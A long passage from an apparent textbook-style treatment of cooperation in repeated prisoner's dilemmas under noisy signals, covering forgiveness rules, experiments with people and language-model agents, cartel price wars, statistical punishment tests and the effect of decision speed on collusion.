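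This works for observation errors too. If A misreads B's cooperation, A defects in the next round, both defect in the round after that, and then they cooperate again. The agents only need to recognise that things are going badly for them both, without agreeing on whose fault it was.

Against an agent that always defects, however, the rule is close to hopeless. The victim cooperates, gets −1, defects, gets 0, takes that as a reason to try cooperating again, and so on. The exploiter earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and averages 2, as much as it would get by cooperating, and because the 4 comes first, any discounting at all makes defection the better choice. At δ = 0.9 it is worth 21.1 against 20. The exploiter gains about 5 percent, and the victim's average falls from 2 to −0.5. In general, Boerlijst and colleagues show, the rule is stable only if

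T + δP < R + δR.

In this game, the condition is 4 < 2 + 2δ, which no δ below 1 satisfies. The rule's good reputation comes largely from games with a smaller payoff for defecting against a cooperator. If that payoff were 2.5 here instead of 4, any δ above 1/4 would satisfy the condition.

A longer punishment solves the problem. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a variant, Prudent Pavlov, in which a defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection before both cooperate again. It recovers from both kinds of error. It is stable if three rounds of cooperation are worth more than one successful defection followed by two rounds of punishment, which in this game means 2 + 2δ + 2δ² > 4, or δ above about 0.62. However, the pair now spends two rounds earning nothing after every mistake. With 1 percent execution errors, cooperation is about 95 percent and the average payoff about 1.91, lower than for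 any of the four remedies in the table. Prudent Pavlov may still be the better choice for an agent that cannot trust its own observations and expects its partner to look for weaknesses.

### Waiting for a second defection

The simplest response to a suspicious move is to ignore it unless it happens again. Under tit-for-two-tats, an agent defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row, so an isolated error of either kind doesn't start a feud.

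An agent that knows its partner plays tit-for-two-tats can exploit it by defecting every other round. The exploiter earns 4 and 2 alternately, averaging 3, while its partner averages 0.5. Tit-for-two-tats is therefore not an equilibrium in this game, however patient the agents are. An agent that counted defections would soon notice that its partner defects in half of all rounds, when errors explain defections in only one round in a hundred. To act on that count, it would have to decide when to punish based on the strength of the evidence, which none of these rules does.

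Noise can make leniency more stable, however. Fudenberg and colleagues examined a rule under which an agent switches to permanent defection after two consecutive rounds with a defection by either side. Without errors this is not an equilibrium, because an agent can defect once without changing what happens afterward. With errors, an accidental defection in the round after a deliberate one would end cooperation permanently, and that risk can be enough to deter the deliberate defection. In a game where cooperating gave the partner four times what the cooperator gave up, and another round followed with probability 7/8, they calculated that the rule is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3 and 28 percent.

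### The noisy tournament

The best remedy also depends on which partners an agent meets. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested three remedies among the programs from Axelrod's second tournament, with execution errors added. Contestants had written these programs for a game without noise. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) have since reconstructed the programs in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*.

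Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective in this field. Wu and Axelrod found that contrition worked even better when the other players had adapted to noise. Axelrod later reported that contrite tit-for-tat also did well among the original programs, but that win-stay, lose-shift did not do well, with or without added generosity.

A contrite agent can correct its own mistakes but relies on its partner to correct the partner's. If it defects by mistake against a plain tit-for-tat player, it accepts the retaliation and the matter ends there. If the tit-for-tat player makes the mistake, the contrite agent punishes it, the tit-for-tat player copies the punishment, and the feud continues. A generous agent can end a feud whoever started it, but among partners that make amends, generosity is less necessary and delays the return to cooperation.

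According to Patrick Grim (1996), Nowak and Sigmund's evolutionary simulations also favored generosity among rules that react only to the partner's last move. Once moves were subject to random error, generous tit-for-tat prevailed rather than tit-for-tat itself. Generosity succeeds by raising the total score, and seldom by beating a partner. In a tournament cited in the software manual's *Overview of strategies*, the generous rule came second by average score and 18th by number of matches won. An owner who judges an agent by whether it outscores each partner would probably discard it.

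### How people respond to execution errors

People in experiments tend to wait before they retaliate. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, 384 people in and around Harvard played games in which a computer reversed some of their moves. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8, so the ratio of benefit to cost ranged from 1.5 to 4. The error rate was 1/8 in the main treatments, and 1/16 or 0 in two controls. From the players' moves in their last four games, the researchers estimated what share of them followed each of 11 strategies. "Lenient" here means any strategy that does not punish a first defection, including unconditional cooperation.

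| Benefit-cost ratio | Error rate | Cooperation | Lenient strategies | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 18% | 19% | 29% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 62% | 6% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 60% | 9% | 14% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 63% | 7% | 23% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 82% | 4% | 5% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 40% | 14% | 7% |

At a ratio of 1.5, always defecting is the only equilibrium. At the higher ratios, cooperative equilibria exist, and players cooperated much more. An error rate of 1/16 did not measurably reduce cooperation, but at an error rate of 1/8, cooperation fell by about 20 percentage points.

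Players were more lenient when errors were possible. At a ratio of 4, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection in 42 percent of cases without errors, 77 percent with an error rate of 1/16 and 66 percent with 1/8. Many said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to chance. Players also returned to cooperation more often after punishing, in 47 percent of cases at 1/16 and 32 percent at 1/8, compared with 19 percent without errors. The researchers had no explanation for the drop from 1/16 to 1/8.

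Lenience raised scores in simulated matches against the mix of strategies that people actually used. At a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points per game, tit-for-tat 29.0, permanent retaliation 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. Win-stay, lose-shift would have earned only 25.4. It is an equilibrium in that treatment, and evolutionary models had predicted that people would use it, but the researchers found no sign that anyone did.

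The constant defectors are harder to explain, since they gave up almost a third of what they could have earned. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that noise kept them from learning. A player who expects everyone to defect and never tries cooperating sees little to contradict that belief, and can dismiss a partner's cooperative move as an error. Kindness seems to explain little about why other players were lenient. The amount players gave away in a separate sharing task did not predict their leniency, which suggests that they were lenient because they expected to earn more that way.

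Players did little to exploit lenient opponents, though they could have earned more by doing so. Defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2 percent more than the best cooperative strategy at a ratio of 4, and about 1 percent more at a ratio of 2.5. At a ratio of 2, the best strategy was to defect first and then cooperate until three rounds in a row contained a defection, which would have earned over 5 percent more. No measurable share of players used either strategy. This is less reassuring for automated agents, because a program that searches systematically for the best reply can find small advantages that people overlook in a 90-minute session.

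In 2016, as part of a project on replication in economics, Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment of Fudenberg and colleagues and found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the main result. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that participants cooperated less when noise affected a partner who followed strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could counter the effect. Neither experiment tested how people handle observation errors, because in both the errors changed what the partner actually received.

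### What longer memory adds

A lenient agent waits for a second defection before retaliating, so it has to remember the first. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 76 percent of players used strategies based on at most the previous round in games without errors, but only 33 percent did in games with errors.

Theorists have often treated remembering more than one round as unnecessary, partly because an earlier result suggested that it gives no advantage in a match between two players. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) asked instead which kinds of rule help cooperation spread through a population. Their agents sit on a network, play repeated games with their neighbours, and tend to imitate neighbours who earn more. They measured the benefit-cost ratio at which agents cooperate more than half the time.

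On a network where one-off games would need a ratio of 10, the formula of Sun and colleagues gives a requirement of 3.4 if the games repeat forever without errors and agents choose among all deterministic rules that react to the partner's last move. If the rules may also depend on the agent's own last move, the requirement falls to 1.9. Any error rate above zero raises the 3.4 back to 10, so repetition no longer helps agents that react only to the partner's last move. The likely cause is that tit-for-tat is the only rule in that set that rewards cooperation, and a population of tit-for-tat players that make occasional errors cooperates only half the time, as calculated at the start of this section. Rules that also use the agent's own last move keep their advantage when errors are rare but become a hindrance when errors are common.

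Longer memory lowered the requirement further, provided that relationships were likely to last, because agents in short ones had too little history to use. Sun and colleagues also found that deterministic rules generally supported cooperation better than random ones. This is better evidence about which kinds of rule help cooperation evolve than about whether a designer should avoid random rules such as generous tit-for-tat. Their measure averages over every rule of each type, including many that nobody would choose, and assumes that earnings only weakly influence imitation.

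Designers may have limited control over the rule when the agent is a language model. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, play 10,000 ten-round games against copies of themselves without noise. A model's own last move generally predicted its next one better than its partner's last move did. An agent like that would echo a partner's mistake less readily than a tit-for-tat player, but it might also persist in its own mistakes and be slow to answer real defection. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changed how often the models cooperated, sometimes in opposite directions for different models. In theory it should have no effect. The forgiveness probability of 1/3, for instance, depends only on ratios between payoffs, so it is the same for cents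 as for thousands of dollars. A model that forgives mistakes at the right rate in a test at one scale may therefore forgive too often or too rarely at another. Unlike players that follow only the rules above, language models can also remedy a mistake by sending a message to explain it.

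## Punishing on uncertain evidence

An agent that forgives mistakes also forgives some deliberate defections. To deter these, it must still punish some of the time, and if its signals are noisy, some of the punishment falls on innocent agents. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a case in which all of the punishment falls on innocent firms.

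In one model, several firms sell the same product and agree to restrict output, which keeps the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. The price also depends on demand, which varies randomly and isn't observed by any firm, so a low price may mean that a rival overproduced or only that customers bought less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all raise output to the level they would choose if they cared only about the current period, and profits drop. After a fixed number of periods, they restrict output again.

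Overproducing raises a firm's profit now but makes a price war more likely. If the agreement balances these two effects, no firm gains by cheating, so none cheats, and every price war starts because demand was weak. The firms can work this out, so when the price falls, they know that nobody has cheated. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and the agreement would collapse. Once the price war has begun, a firm that restricted its output alone would only lose money.

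In this model, recurrent price collapses keep the cartel together. Two pricing agents that regularly retaliate against each other may likewise have a stable arrangement. An outsider could easily misread such a market, because recurrent collapses had a reputation as a sign that firms were trying and failing to form a cartel, which seemed to make intervention unnecessary.

### What false alarms cost

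Pearce and colleagues derived a formula for the loss from these punishments when two agents share one signal. Suppose a bad signal appears with probability p if both cooperate and with a higher probability q if one defects, and each agent loses L points in the punishment that follows each bad signal. The likelihood ratio ℓ = q/p is how many times more probable the bad signal is after a defection.

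An agent that defects gains g now and raises the chance of punishment by q − p, so the threat deters it if (q − p)L ≥ g. The smallest sufficient punishment is L = g/(q − p). Agents that cooperate still set it off with probability p in each round, at an average cost of

pL = pg/(q − p) = g/(ℓ − 1).

If mutual cooperation pays π per round and mutual defection pays 0, the best average payoff is therefore

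v = π − g/(ℓ − 1).

With the standard payoffs, π and g are both 2:

| Likelihood ratio ℓ | Best average payoff | Share of the gains from cooperation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0 | all |
| 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 9 | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| 21 | 1.9 | 5% |

At a ratio of 2, a punishment just large enough to deter defection cancels everything innocent agents gain by cooperating, so they may as well defect from the start.

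The discount factor does not appear in the formula. Agents must be patient enough to have L points of future payoff to lose, but more patience than that gains them nothing. Suppose a bad signal appears in 10 percent of rounds after cooperation and 30 percent after defection, so that ℓ = 3 and L = 10. Permanent defection, the harshest punishment, takes away δv/(1 − δ) points, which reaches 10 when δ is about 0.91. More patient agents can use shorter punishments. At δ = 0.99, about 11 rounds of mutual defection after each bad signal are enough, and at 0.999 about ten. Since a bad signal arrives after ten cooperative rounds on average, the agents spend about half their time defecting, however patient they are.

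Better evidence reduces the loss, and agents can sometimes improve their evidence by ignoring most of what they observe. Suppose two network agents find that long floods of requests occur in 1 percent of rounds when both cooperate and 10 percent when one defects. If they punish only after long floods, ℓ is 10 and the best average payoff rises from 1 to 1.78. Because the agents punish less often, each punishment must take away about 22 points instead of 10, and the minimum δ rises slightly to 0.93. The length of a round also affects ℓ, since a shorter round provides less evidence.

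### Making the suspect pay

A price war hurts both sides. It is the only punishment available to Green and Porter's firms, which see one price for the whole market and choose only how much to produce, so they can neither identify a cheat nor punish one firm alone. If the signals do suggest which agent cheated, the agents can make the suspect compensate the other, which preserves the earnings a price war would destroy.

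Suppose each agent has its own public report, which is bad in 10 percent of rounds if the agent cooperates and 30 percent if it defects. An agent with a bad report must again lose 10 points. If those points go to the other agent and both cooperate, each loses 1 point and gains 1 point per round on average. Both still have the same reason to cooperate, but their average payoff is 2 instead of 1.

An agent that cannot transfer money can compensate another by cooperating while the other defects. In each such round, the first agent gives up 3 points and the other gains only 2, so a third of the compensation is lost. Patient agents can reduce this loss by keeping a running balance, letting opposing debts cancel, and settling only when one side owes a lot.

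Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) show in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. The central condition is that the signals distinguish between players. There must be patterns of play from which no deviation by one player produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by another. Noise then barely reduces the payoffs that very patient agents can sustain. A shared counter that records only the total load on a link fails the condition, but separate counters for each agent's traffic can satisfy it even if they are inaccurate.

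*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a prisoner's dilemma in which the public signal cannot show who defected. The signal is good with probability 90 percent if both players cooperate, 80 percent if either one defects alone, and 10 percent if both defect. Because the players cannot tell whom to punish, they have to punish in ways that reduce their total payoff, and this loss does not vanish as they become more patient. They can do slightly better by occasionally defecting at random. If one player is already defecting, a second defection raises the probability of a bad signal from 20 to 90 percent, which helps to expose cheating. But the random defections also lower payoffs, so the best symmetric payoff rises by only about 4 percent.

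### When neither agent knows what the other saw

Both price wars and compensation require the agents to agree on when a punishment begins. Under private monitoring they have no shared signal, and an agent that is sure its partner is cooperating would dismiss a bad signal as noise. If the errors in their signals are independent, any cooperative equilibrium must therefore at some point leave an agent indifferent between punishing and cooperating.

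Piccione and, separately, Ely and Välimäki constructed belief-free equilibria in 2002. In these equilibria, each agent chooses its randomisation so that the other earns the same by cooperating as by defecting, whatever either has seen so far. Neither agent therefore has to guess what the other knows.

Suppose each agent's private signal is wrong 10 percent of the time and δ is 0.9. An agent starts by cooperating. After a bad signal, it switches to defection with probability 17 percent. While defecting, it returns to cooperation with probability 8.5 percent after each good signal. Its partner expects an average payoff of 1.75 per round when the agent is in its cooperative phase and 0.125 when it is in its defecting phase, whether the partner cooperates or defects now. The cost formula also gives 1.75 for ℓ = 9, the likelihood ratio of a signal with 10 percent errors. This construction fails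 with the weaker 10 and 30 percent signals, because an agent that forgave often enough to make its partner willing to cooperate during a punishment would leave the partner better off than in the cooperative phase.

This indifference depends on the exact value of δ. The 17 percent is right only for δ = 0.9, and at δ = 0.95 the correct figure is about 8 percent. If A is slightly more patient than B assumed, A strictly prefers to cooperate and stops carrying out its own punishments, which leaves B free to defect. Cavounidis and colleagues ask which strategies remain optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor. Many cooperative outcomes pass this test under perfect monitoring, but in the prisoner's dilemma with private, independent signals, only permanent defection does. The result is important for agents that don't know exactly how long a relationship will last, since that makes them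 uncertain about δ.

Correlation between the signals can make cheating easier to detect. The sales of two firms with similar prices tend to rise and fall together, but they diverge if one firm secretly undercuts the other. Comparing the two sales figures may then reveal cheating that neither figure reveals alone. Awaya and Krishna developed this idea in theory, and Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether people can use it. They made both signals public, as if each player had truthfully reported a private signal.

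Students in Konstanz played prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with probability 0.8. Each signal was wrong 20 percent of the time. In one treatment the errors were independent. In the other, players who chose the same action always got identical signals, so a mismatch proved that someone had defected. Cooperating until the first mismatch and defecting from then on is an equilibrium in this second treatment if the continuation probability is at least 0.54. With independent errors, cooperation required a continuation probability of at least 0.81, just above the actual 0.8.

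Correlation should therefore have raised cooperation, but the rate was 78 percent with it and 79 percent without. The players understood the signals. Bao and colleagues estimate that 56 percent of those with correlated signals used strategies that punished a mismatch, and most of these never forgave. With independent errors, 76 percent cooperated unconditionally. A cooperating player who saw a good signal about itself and a bad one about its partner kept cooperating 79 percent of the time if the errors were independent, but only 33 percent if they were correlated. Players with certain evidence no longer gave their partners the benefit of the doubt, and because some players did defect, cooperation declined faster over the first five rounds than it did with independent errors.

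The experiment may overstate how forgiving people are when evidence is weak. The players had two minutes to chat before each game, and most used the time to propose mutual cooperation. The discount factor was also so close to the threshold of 0.81 that the theoretical obstacle to cooperation was small.

### A limit for every kind of monitoring

The results so far depend on who sees the signals and whether those signals identify a suspect. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound on the average gain from a deviation, √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance), applies in all these cases.

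Take the 10 and 30 percent signals again, and suppose two agents want to cooperate in 90 percent of rounds and both defect in the rest. An agent that always defected would gain 2 in each cooperative round and nothing in the others, or 1.8 on average. The detectability of a defection in a cooperative round is

(0.3 − 0.1)²/0.1 + (0.7 − 0.9)²/0.9 ≈ 0.44.

Averaged over all rounds, it is 0.40, because the agent is already defecting in the remaining tenth. Each agent earns 2 in 90 percent of rounds and 0 in 10 percent, which gives a variance of 0.36. At δ = 0.9, the bound is √(9 × 0.40 × 0.36), or about 1.14. That is less than 1.8, so no equilibrium produces this much cooperation in this pattern. The bound reaches 1.8 when δ is about 0.96.

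The variance appears in the bound because rewards and punishments work by making some rounds better than others. If the agents cooperated in every round, the variance would be zero, and so would the bound. Agents with noisy signals must therefore spend some rounds not cooperating, even if nobody cheats. If they took turns exploiting each other in those rounds instead of both defecting, their payoffs would vary more, and the required δ would fall to about 0.93.

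Agents deter defection by making later payoffs depend on the signal, and these payoffs must vary more when the signal is less informative. All this variation must come from the rounds the agents play, so the variance of their payoffs limits the total. They can make later play depend heavily on one round, but this leaves less variation with which to reward or punish behaviour in the others. Earlier bounds on the gain that agents can deter were derived one round at a time and grew in proportion to δ/(1 − δ). Averaging over the whole game gives a tighter bound that grows with the square root of δ/(1 − δ), so agents need a hundredfold increase in δ/(1 − δ) to deter a gain ten times as large.

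The limit holds regardless of who sees which signals, even if a neutral mediator collects them all and privately tells each agent what to do. It assumes that every signal is possible after every action. The correlated signals in the Konstanz experiment did not meet this assumption, because a mismatch never followed mutual cooperation. Two players who relied on mismatches could therefore cooperate in every round.

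Passing the test is not enough for cooperation. At δ = 0.96, the bound no longer rules out 90 percent cooperation, which would give each agent a payoff of 1.8 per round. But with only one shared signal of this quality, the cost formula limits the agents to an average payoff of 1 in any symmetric equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a partial converse for public monitoring with a separate signal about each player. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, and no signal is too rare, the players can sustain almost any payoffs that improve on mutual defection.

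### Testing before punishing

Agents can also wait for evidence from many rounds before punishing. Anti-doping authorities do this with the Athlete Biological Passport, sanctioning athletes once their record of biological measurements becomes sufficiently implausible for a clean athlete. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid et al., 2026) uses the passport as an example of cooperation that relies on statistical tests. Theorists had already proved folk theorems for many kinds of noisy monitoring, including Sugaya's (2022) for private signals, but most proofs show only that suitable strategies exist. Capitaine and colleagues wanted a procedure that an agent could run.

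The players agree on probabilities, for instance that each will cooperate in 80 percent of rounds, chosen at random. Everyone sees the actual moves without error, so the method does not directly cover misread moves. But players can't be sure whether a run of defections is due to chance or a departure from the agreed 80 percent.

The first version keeps a running score for each player, starting at 1. After each move, it multiplies the player's score by the (slightly smoothed) frequency of that move in the player's past play, divided by the move's agreed probability. If the agreement is to defect 20 percent of the time and a player has defected in 40 percent of past rounds, another defection multiplies its score by about 0.4/0.2 = 2, and a cooperative move multiplies it by about 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Permanent punishment starts when any player's score reaches a limit, which for two players might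 be 40. A player that keeps to the agreement has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching that limit, so if both players keep to it, the chance of a false punishment is at most 5 percent over the infinite game. Under grim trigger with noisy signals, a false punishment is certain eventually.

A player that defects 40 percent of the time would, by a rough calculation, reach the limit after about 50 rounds. One that defects 22 percent of the time could continue for thousands of rounds but would gain very little. The equilibrium is therefore only approximate, because players may be able to gain slightly by deviating and the theory assumes that they do not. The theory also considers only deviations with a fixed probability of defecting. A player that behaved well for 10,000 rounds and then began to defect would be harder to catch, because the test averages its new behaviour with its long clean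 record.

To deal with this, the second version divides the game into blocks and judges each block separately. For two players, with blocks of 500 rounds and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 0.04 percent per block. A past record no longer protects anyone, and the result covers every possible deviation. However, a defector can go unpunished until the end of a block, and because the blocks continue indefinitely, a false alarm will eventually occur.

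This version also needs a weaker form of subgame perfection, in which following the strategy has to be nearly optimal only after histories that are likely to occur. For example, so many defections might occur by chance early in a block that punishment is almost inevitable. An innocent player would then have little reason to cooperate for the rest of the block. Such histories are rare if the blocks are long, but a designer who cares about the worst case might not want to ignore them.

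Both versions can bring very patient players close to their full cooperative payoffs, with much smaller losses than the formula for a single noisy signal gives. They do this by pooling evidence from many rounds, testing each player separately, and tolerating small gains from cheating.

### Large groups

Suppose many AI agents share an online service. Each has agreed to limit its requests, but they can see only the total load. As the group grows, one agent's excess requests become harder to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, so the others have less evidence for punishing it.

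The bound shows how quickly this becomes a problem. In this example, the shared signal is the percentage of agents that cooperated, plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each agent earns 2 when all cooperate and 0 when all defect, and a lone defector gains an extra 2, as in the two-agent game. The last column gives the δ below which the bound rules out 90 percent cooperation.

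| Number of agents | Effect of one defection on the signal | δ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 points | 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.5 points | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 points | 0.99999 |

Here a group ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much patience, measured by δ/(1 − δ). It needs only about ten times as much if the signal averages independent errors in the measurement of each agent, because those errors partly cancel in a large group.

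Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion using differential privacy, a standard from computer science for publishing statistics without revealing anything about one person's data. A signal meets the standard if no single player's action can change the probability of any outcome by much. Two small numbers, ε and γ, limit the change in relative and absolute terms. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the players cannot deter any deviation that gains more than

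δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

Suppose one agent can shift the probability of any outcome by at most 1 percentage point, so that ε is 0 and γ is 0.01. At δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.09. Payoffs in the standard game range from −1 to 4, so the gain of 2 from defecting is 0.4 when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The agents cannot deter defection unless δ is at least 0.976. The result holds for both public and private signals. In every round, the agents must behave almost as if they were playing only once.

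The theorem assumes that each player can work out its payoff from its own action and signal. It therefore applies mainly to games in which one player's choice has little effect on any other player's payoff, since a large effect would reveal the choice. It also depends on the agents seeing only an aggregate. If the online service published a reasonably accurate log of each agent's requests, the other agents could identify one that exceeded its limit, no matter how many used the service.

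## Deciding faster on noisy evidence

The previous section treated likelihood ratios as fixed, but for many signals the ratio depends on how long a round lasts, since a minute of sales figures contains less evidence than a day of them. Shortening the round has two opposing effects on cooperation. Defection is profitable for less time, but players have less information for each decision. When signals are clear, only the first effect exists, which is why cooperation kept rising as the reaction lag shrank in Friedman and Oprea's experiment.

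Whether the second effect arises depends on the source of the noise. Some noise comes with each move. If a price feed randomly misreports one posted price in ten, sellers that post every minute instead of every hour get sixty reports an hour, each as reliable as the hourly one was. The likelihood ratio ℓ stays at 9, so the average payoff v = π − g/(ℓ − 1) stays at 1.75, and the shorter period only reduces the patience the sellers need.

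Other noise averages out over time, and this is the type that can make speed harmful. Customers arrive irregularly, so a price that depends on demand fluctuates from minute to minute. An hour of data contains a fixed amount of information however the sellers divide it up. Suppose a defection lowers the average price by 1, and the random error in that average has a standard deviation of 0.5 over an hour. The defection then shifts the hourly average by two standard deviations. Over a minute, the error has a standard deviation of about 3.9, so the same defection shifts the average by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

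### Signals that arrive at random moments

Pearce and colleagues studied the problem with signals that arrive one at a time. Suppose two network agents share a link. Neither sees the other's traffic, but both see when the link fails. Failures occur at random, averaging λ per hour if both agents keep to their limits and μ per hour if one exceeds its limit. The payoffs π and g are now rates per hour.

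Failures are bad news, because they are more frequent after a defection. In a short period of t hours, the chance of a failure is about λt if both cooperate and μt if one defects. The ratio of the two is μ/λ however short the period is, so the formula gives

v = π − gλ/(μ − λ).

The agents must also have enough to lose. Permanent defection takes away future payoffs worth v/r. A defector gains g an hour and causes μ − λ extra failures an hour, each of which could end cooperation, so deterrence requires (μ − λ)v/r ≥ g. Substituting for v gives

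g ≤ (μ − λ)π/(r + λ).

With the standard payoffs, π and g are both 2. In this example, there is one failure an hour under cooperation, and r = 0.1, which corresponds to a relationship expected to last ten hours. If defection raises the rate to three failures an hour, the right-hand side is about 3.6 and the agents can sustain an average payoff of 1. If defection raises it only to 1.9, the right-hand side is about 1.6 and the agents cannot sustain any cooperation.

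The agents might instead see successes, such as completed backups, which come three times an hour if both cooperate and once an hour if one defects. These signals are good news, so only their absence can suggest defection. The probability of a period without a backup is e^(−3t) after cooperation and e^(−t) after defection, so the likelihood ratio is e^(2t). For a one-hour period it is 7.4. For a one-minute period it is only 1.03, because a minute passes without a backup 95 percent of the time if both cooperate and 98 percent of the time if one defects. Since ℓ must exceed 2 for these payoffs, the agents cannot sustain cooperation when the period is shorter than about 21 minutes, however patient they are.

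The table compares these two signals with the fluctuating price described above. It gives the highest average payoff the agents can sustain with r = 0.1 if they cooperate until a shared signal sets off a punishment.

| Decision period | Failures (bad news) | Backups (good news) | Fluctuating price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 1.98 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| 30 minutes | 1.95 | 0.84 | 1.95 |
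| 6 minutes | 1.75 | 0 | 1.59 |
| 36 seconds | 1.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Approaching zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the period is seven hours, agents gain from defecting for so long that even perfect information would not help. Shortening the period to an hour makes nearly full cooperation possible with each of the three signals, but shortening it further destroys some or all of that cooperation. Even with bad news, the agents lose about half of what they had at one hour. With an hour of data, they can punish only after hours with at least five failures, which occur 0.4 percent of the time under cooperation and 18 percent after a defection. In 36 seconds they almost never see more than one failure, so they have to punish single failures some of the time.

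### Why steady noise is the hardest case

The last column of the table illustrates a theorem by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. It concerns two firms in a market like Green and Porter's, where each sees a noisy price but not the other's output. As the time between decisions shrinks to zero, the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to what they would earn by competing. The result needs three conditions:

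- Noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
- The firms can respond to it quickly.
- The signal depends only on total output, so it cannot show which firm overproduced.

Suppose the firms start a price war whenever the price falls below some cutoff. Making the period a hundred times shorter divides the gain from one period of cheating by 100, so the firms can deter cheating even if it raises the chance of a price war by only a hundredth as much as before. But with the cutoff that achieves this, the probability of a false alarm in each period falls only about tenfold, because it shrinks roughly with the square root of the period's length. The firms apply the test a hundred times as often, so they start about ten times as many price wars per year when no one has cheated. As the period gets shorter still, the price wars eventually cost the firms more than they earn from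 colluding.

Very low prices are strong evidence of cheating, but they are so rare that a price war triggered only by them would have to be enormous to deter anyone, and there is a limit to how much a firm can lose. More patience raises that limit. For any fixed period length, sufficiently patient firms can get close to the full monopoly profit. Shortening the period also makes firms more patient from one decision to the next, but it weakens their evidence faster than it raises what they have to lose.

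In the paper's numerical example, sharing a monopoly would give each firm 12.5 percent more profit than competing. With an annual interest rate of 10 percent and 100 decisions a year, the firms can gain at most about 1.5 percent, so most of the possible gain is lost well before decisions become continuous.

Collusion can be impossible even when firms can easily tell from the price chart whether the agreement is holding. This happens in a version of the model where today's price depends partly on yesterday's. The chart reveals months of overproduction but almost nothing about whether a firm overproduced in the last minute, which is the decision the firms have to deter.

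The firms also cannot make a suspect compensate the other, as they could if each had its own report. Suppose they take turns, with one producing the monopoly quantity while the other produces nothing. To stop the idle firm from producing secretly, they agree that a low price extends the active firm's turn. The active firm then has a reason to overproduce, because lowering the price prolongs its turn. Any reward that discourages one firm from overproducing encourages the other to do so, and Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that cash payments between the firms have the same problem.

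A real cartel of companies producing lysine, an amino acid, had a similar problem. They first tried to collude by setting a target price and watching whether the market kept to it. The price fell, and at a dinner in Chicago European executives blamed the American company ADM. ADM was overproducing, but its representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's output every month, and companies that had sold more than their share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. This arrangement let the cartel identify the cheat, and it replaced a continuous stream of prices with monthly totals. The case fits the theory well, but a single case can't show that speed defeated the first agreement, because the companies' inability to identify the cheat might have been enough.

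### Why fast agents can't simply wait

One objection is that an agent able to act every minute need not do so. Two fast agents could agree to review the evidence only once an hour, which would give them every advantage that slower agents have.

The agreement fails because the agents see the evidence as it comes in. Suppose they agree to punish only if a whole hour passes without a completed backup. If both cooperate, the first backup comes after about 20 minutes on average. After that, neither agent can be punished for what it does in the rest of the hour, so both defect until the next review.

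The unravelling is more gradual when the price fluctuates, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz show with a two-period review. A firm that sees a high price in the first period knows that a price war has become unlikely, so it produces more in the second. After a low price it would produce less, to avoid the price war. This chance to correct later makes overproducing in the first period less risky than it would be for a firm with fixed output. Cheating becomes more attractive still because the other firm will also cut its output after a low price, so the cheater keeps all of the gain but shares the cost of avoiding a price war. Most of the harm comes from this second effect. Being able to react sooner can only help an agent acting alone, but here each firm exploits the other's reactions.

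The agents lack a way to commit to being slow. An operator can program an agent to change its output only on the hour, but this works as a commitment only if the other side can check it. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider firms that choose their own decision period before the game begins. If the firms can observe each other's choices, they settle on an intermediate period. If the choices are secret, each firm picks the shortest period available because a faster firm can adjust to the prices it sees, and collusion becomes impossible. An operator with a secretly faster agent would have the same advantage.

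In this model, the slower of two rates determines how much collusion is possible: how often new information arrives and how often agents can act on it. Acting quickly is harmless if no new information arrives between reviews, as is receiving information more often than agents can act on it.

### Releasing evidence late

Someone else can therefore make the agents wait by holding back the evidence. In the previous section's weak-signal example, a shared report is bad in 10 percent of rounds if both agents cooperate and 30 percent if one defects. With a report after every round, each agent loses 1 point per round to noise, half of what cooperation earns. Pearce and colleagues showed what happens if the reports come in batches.

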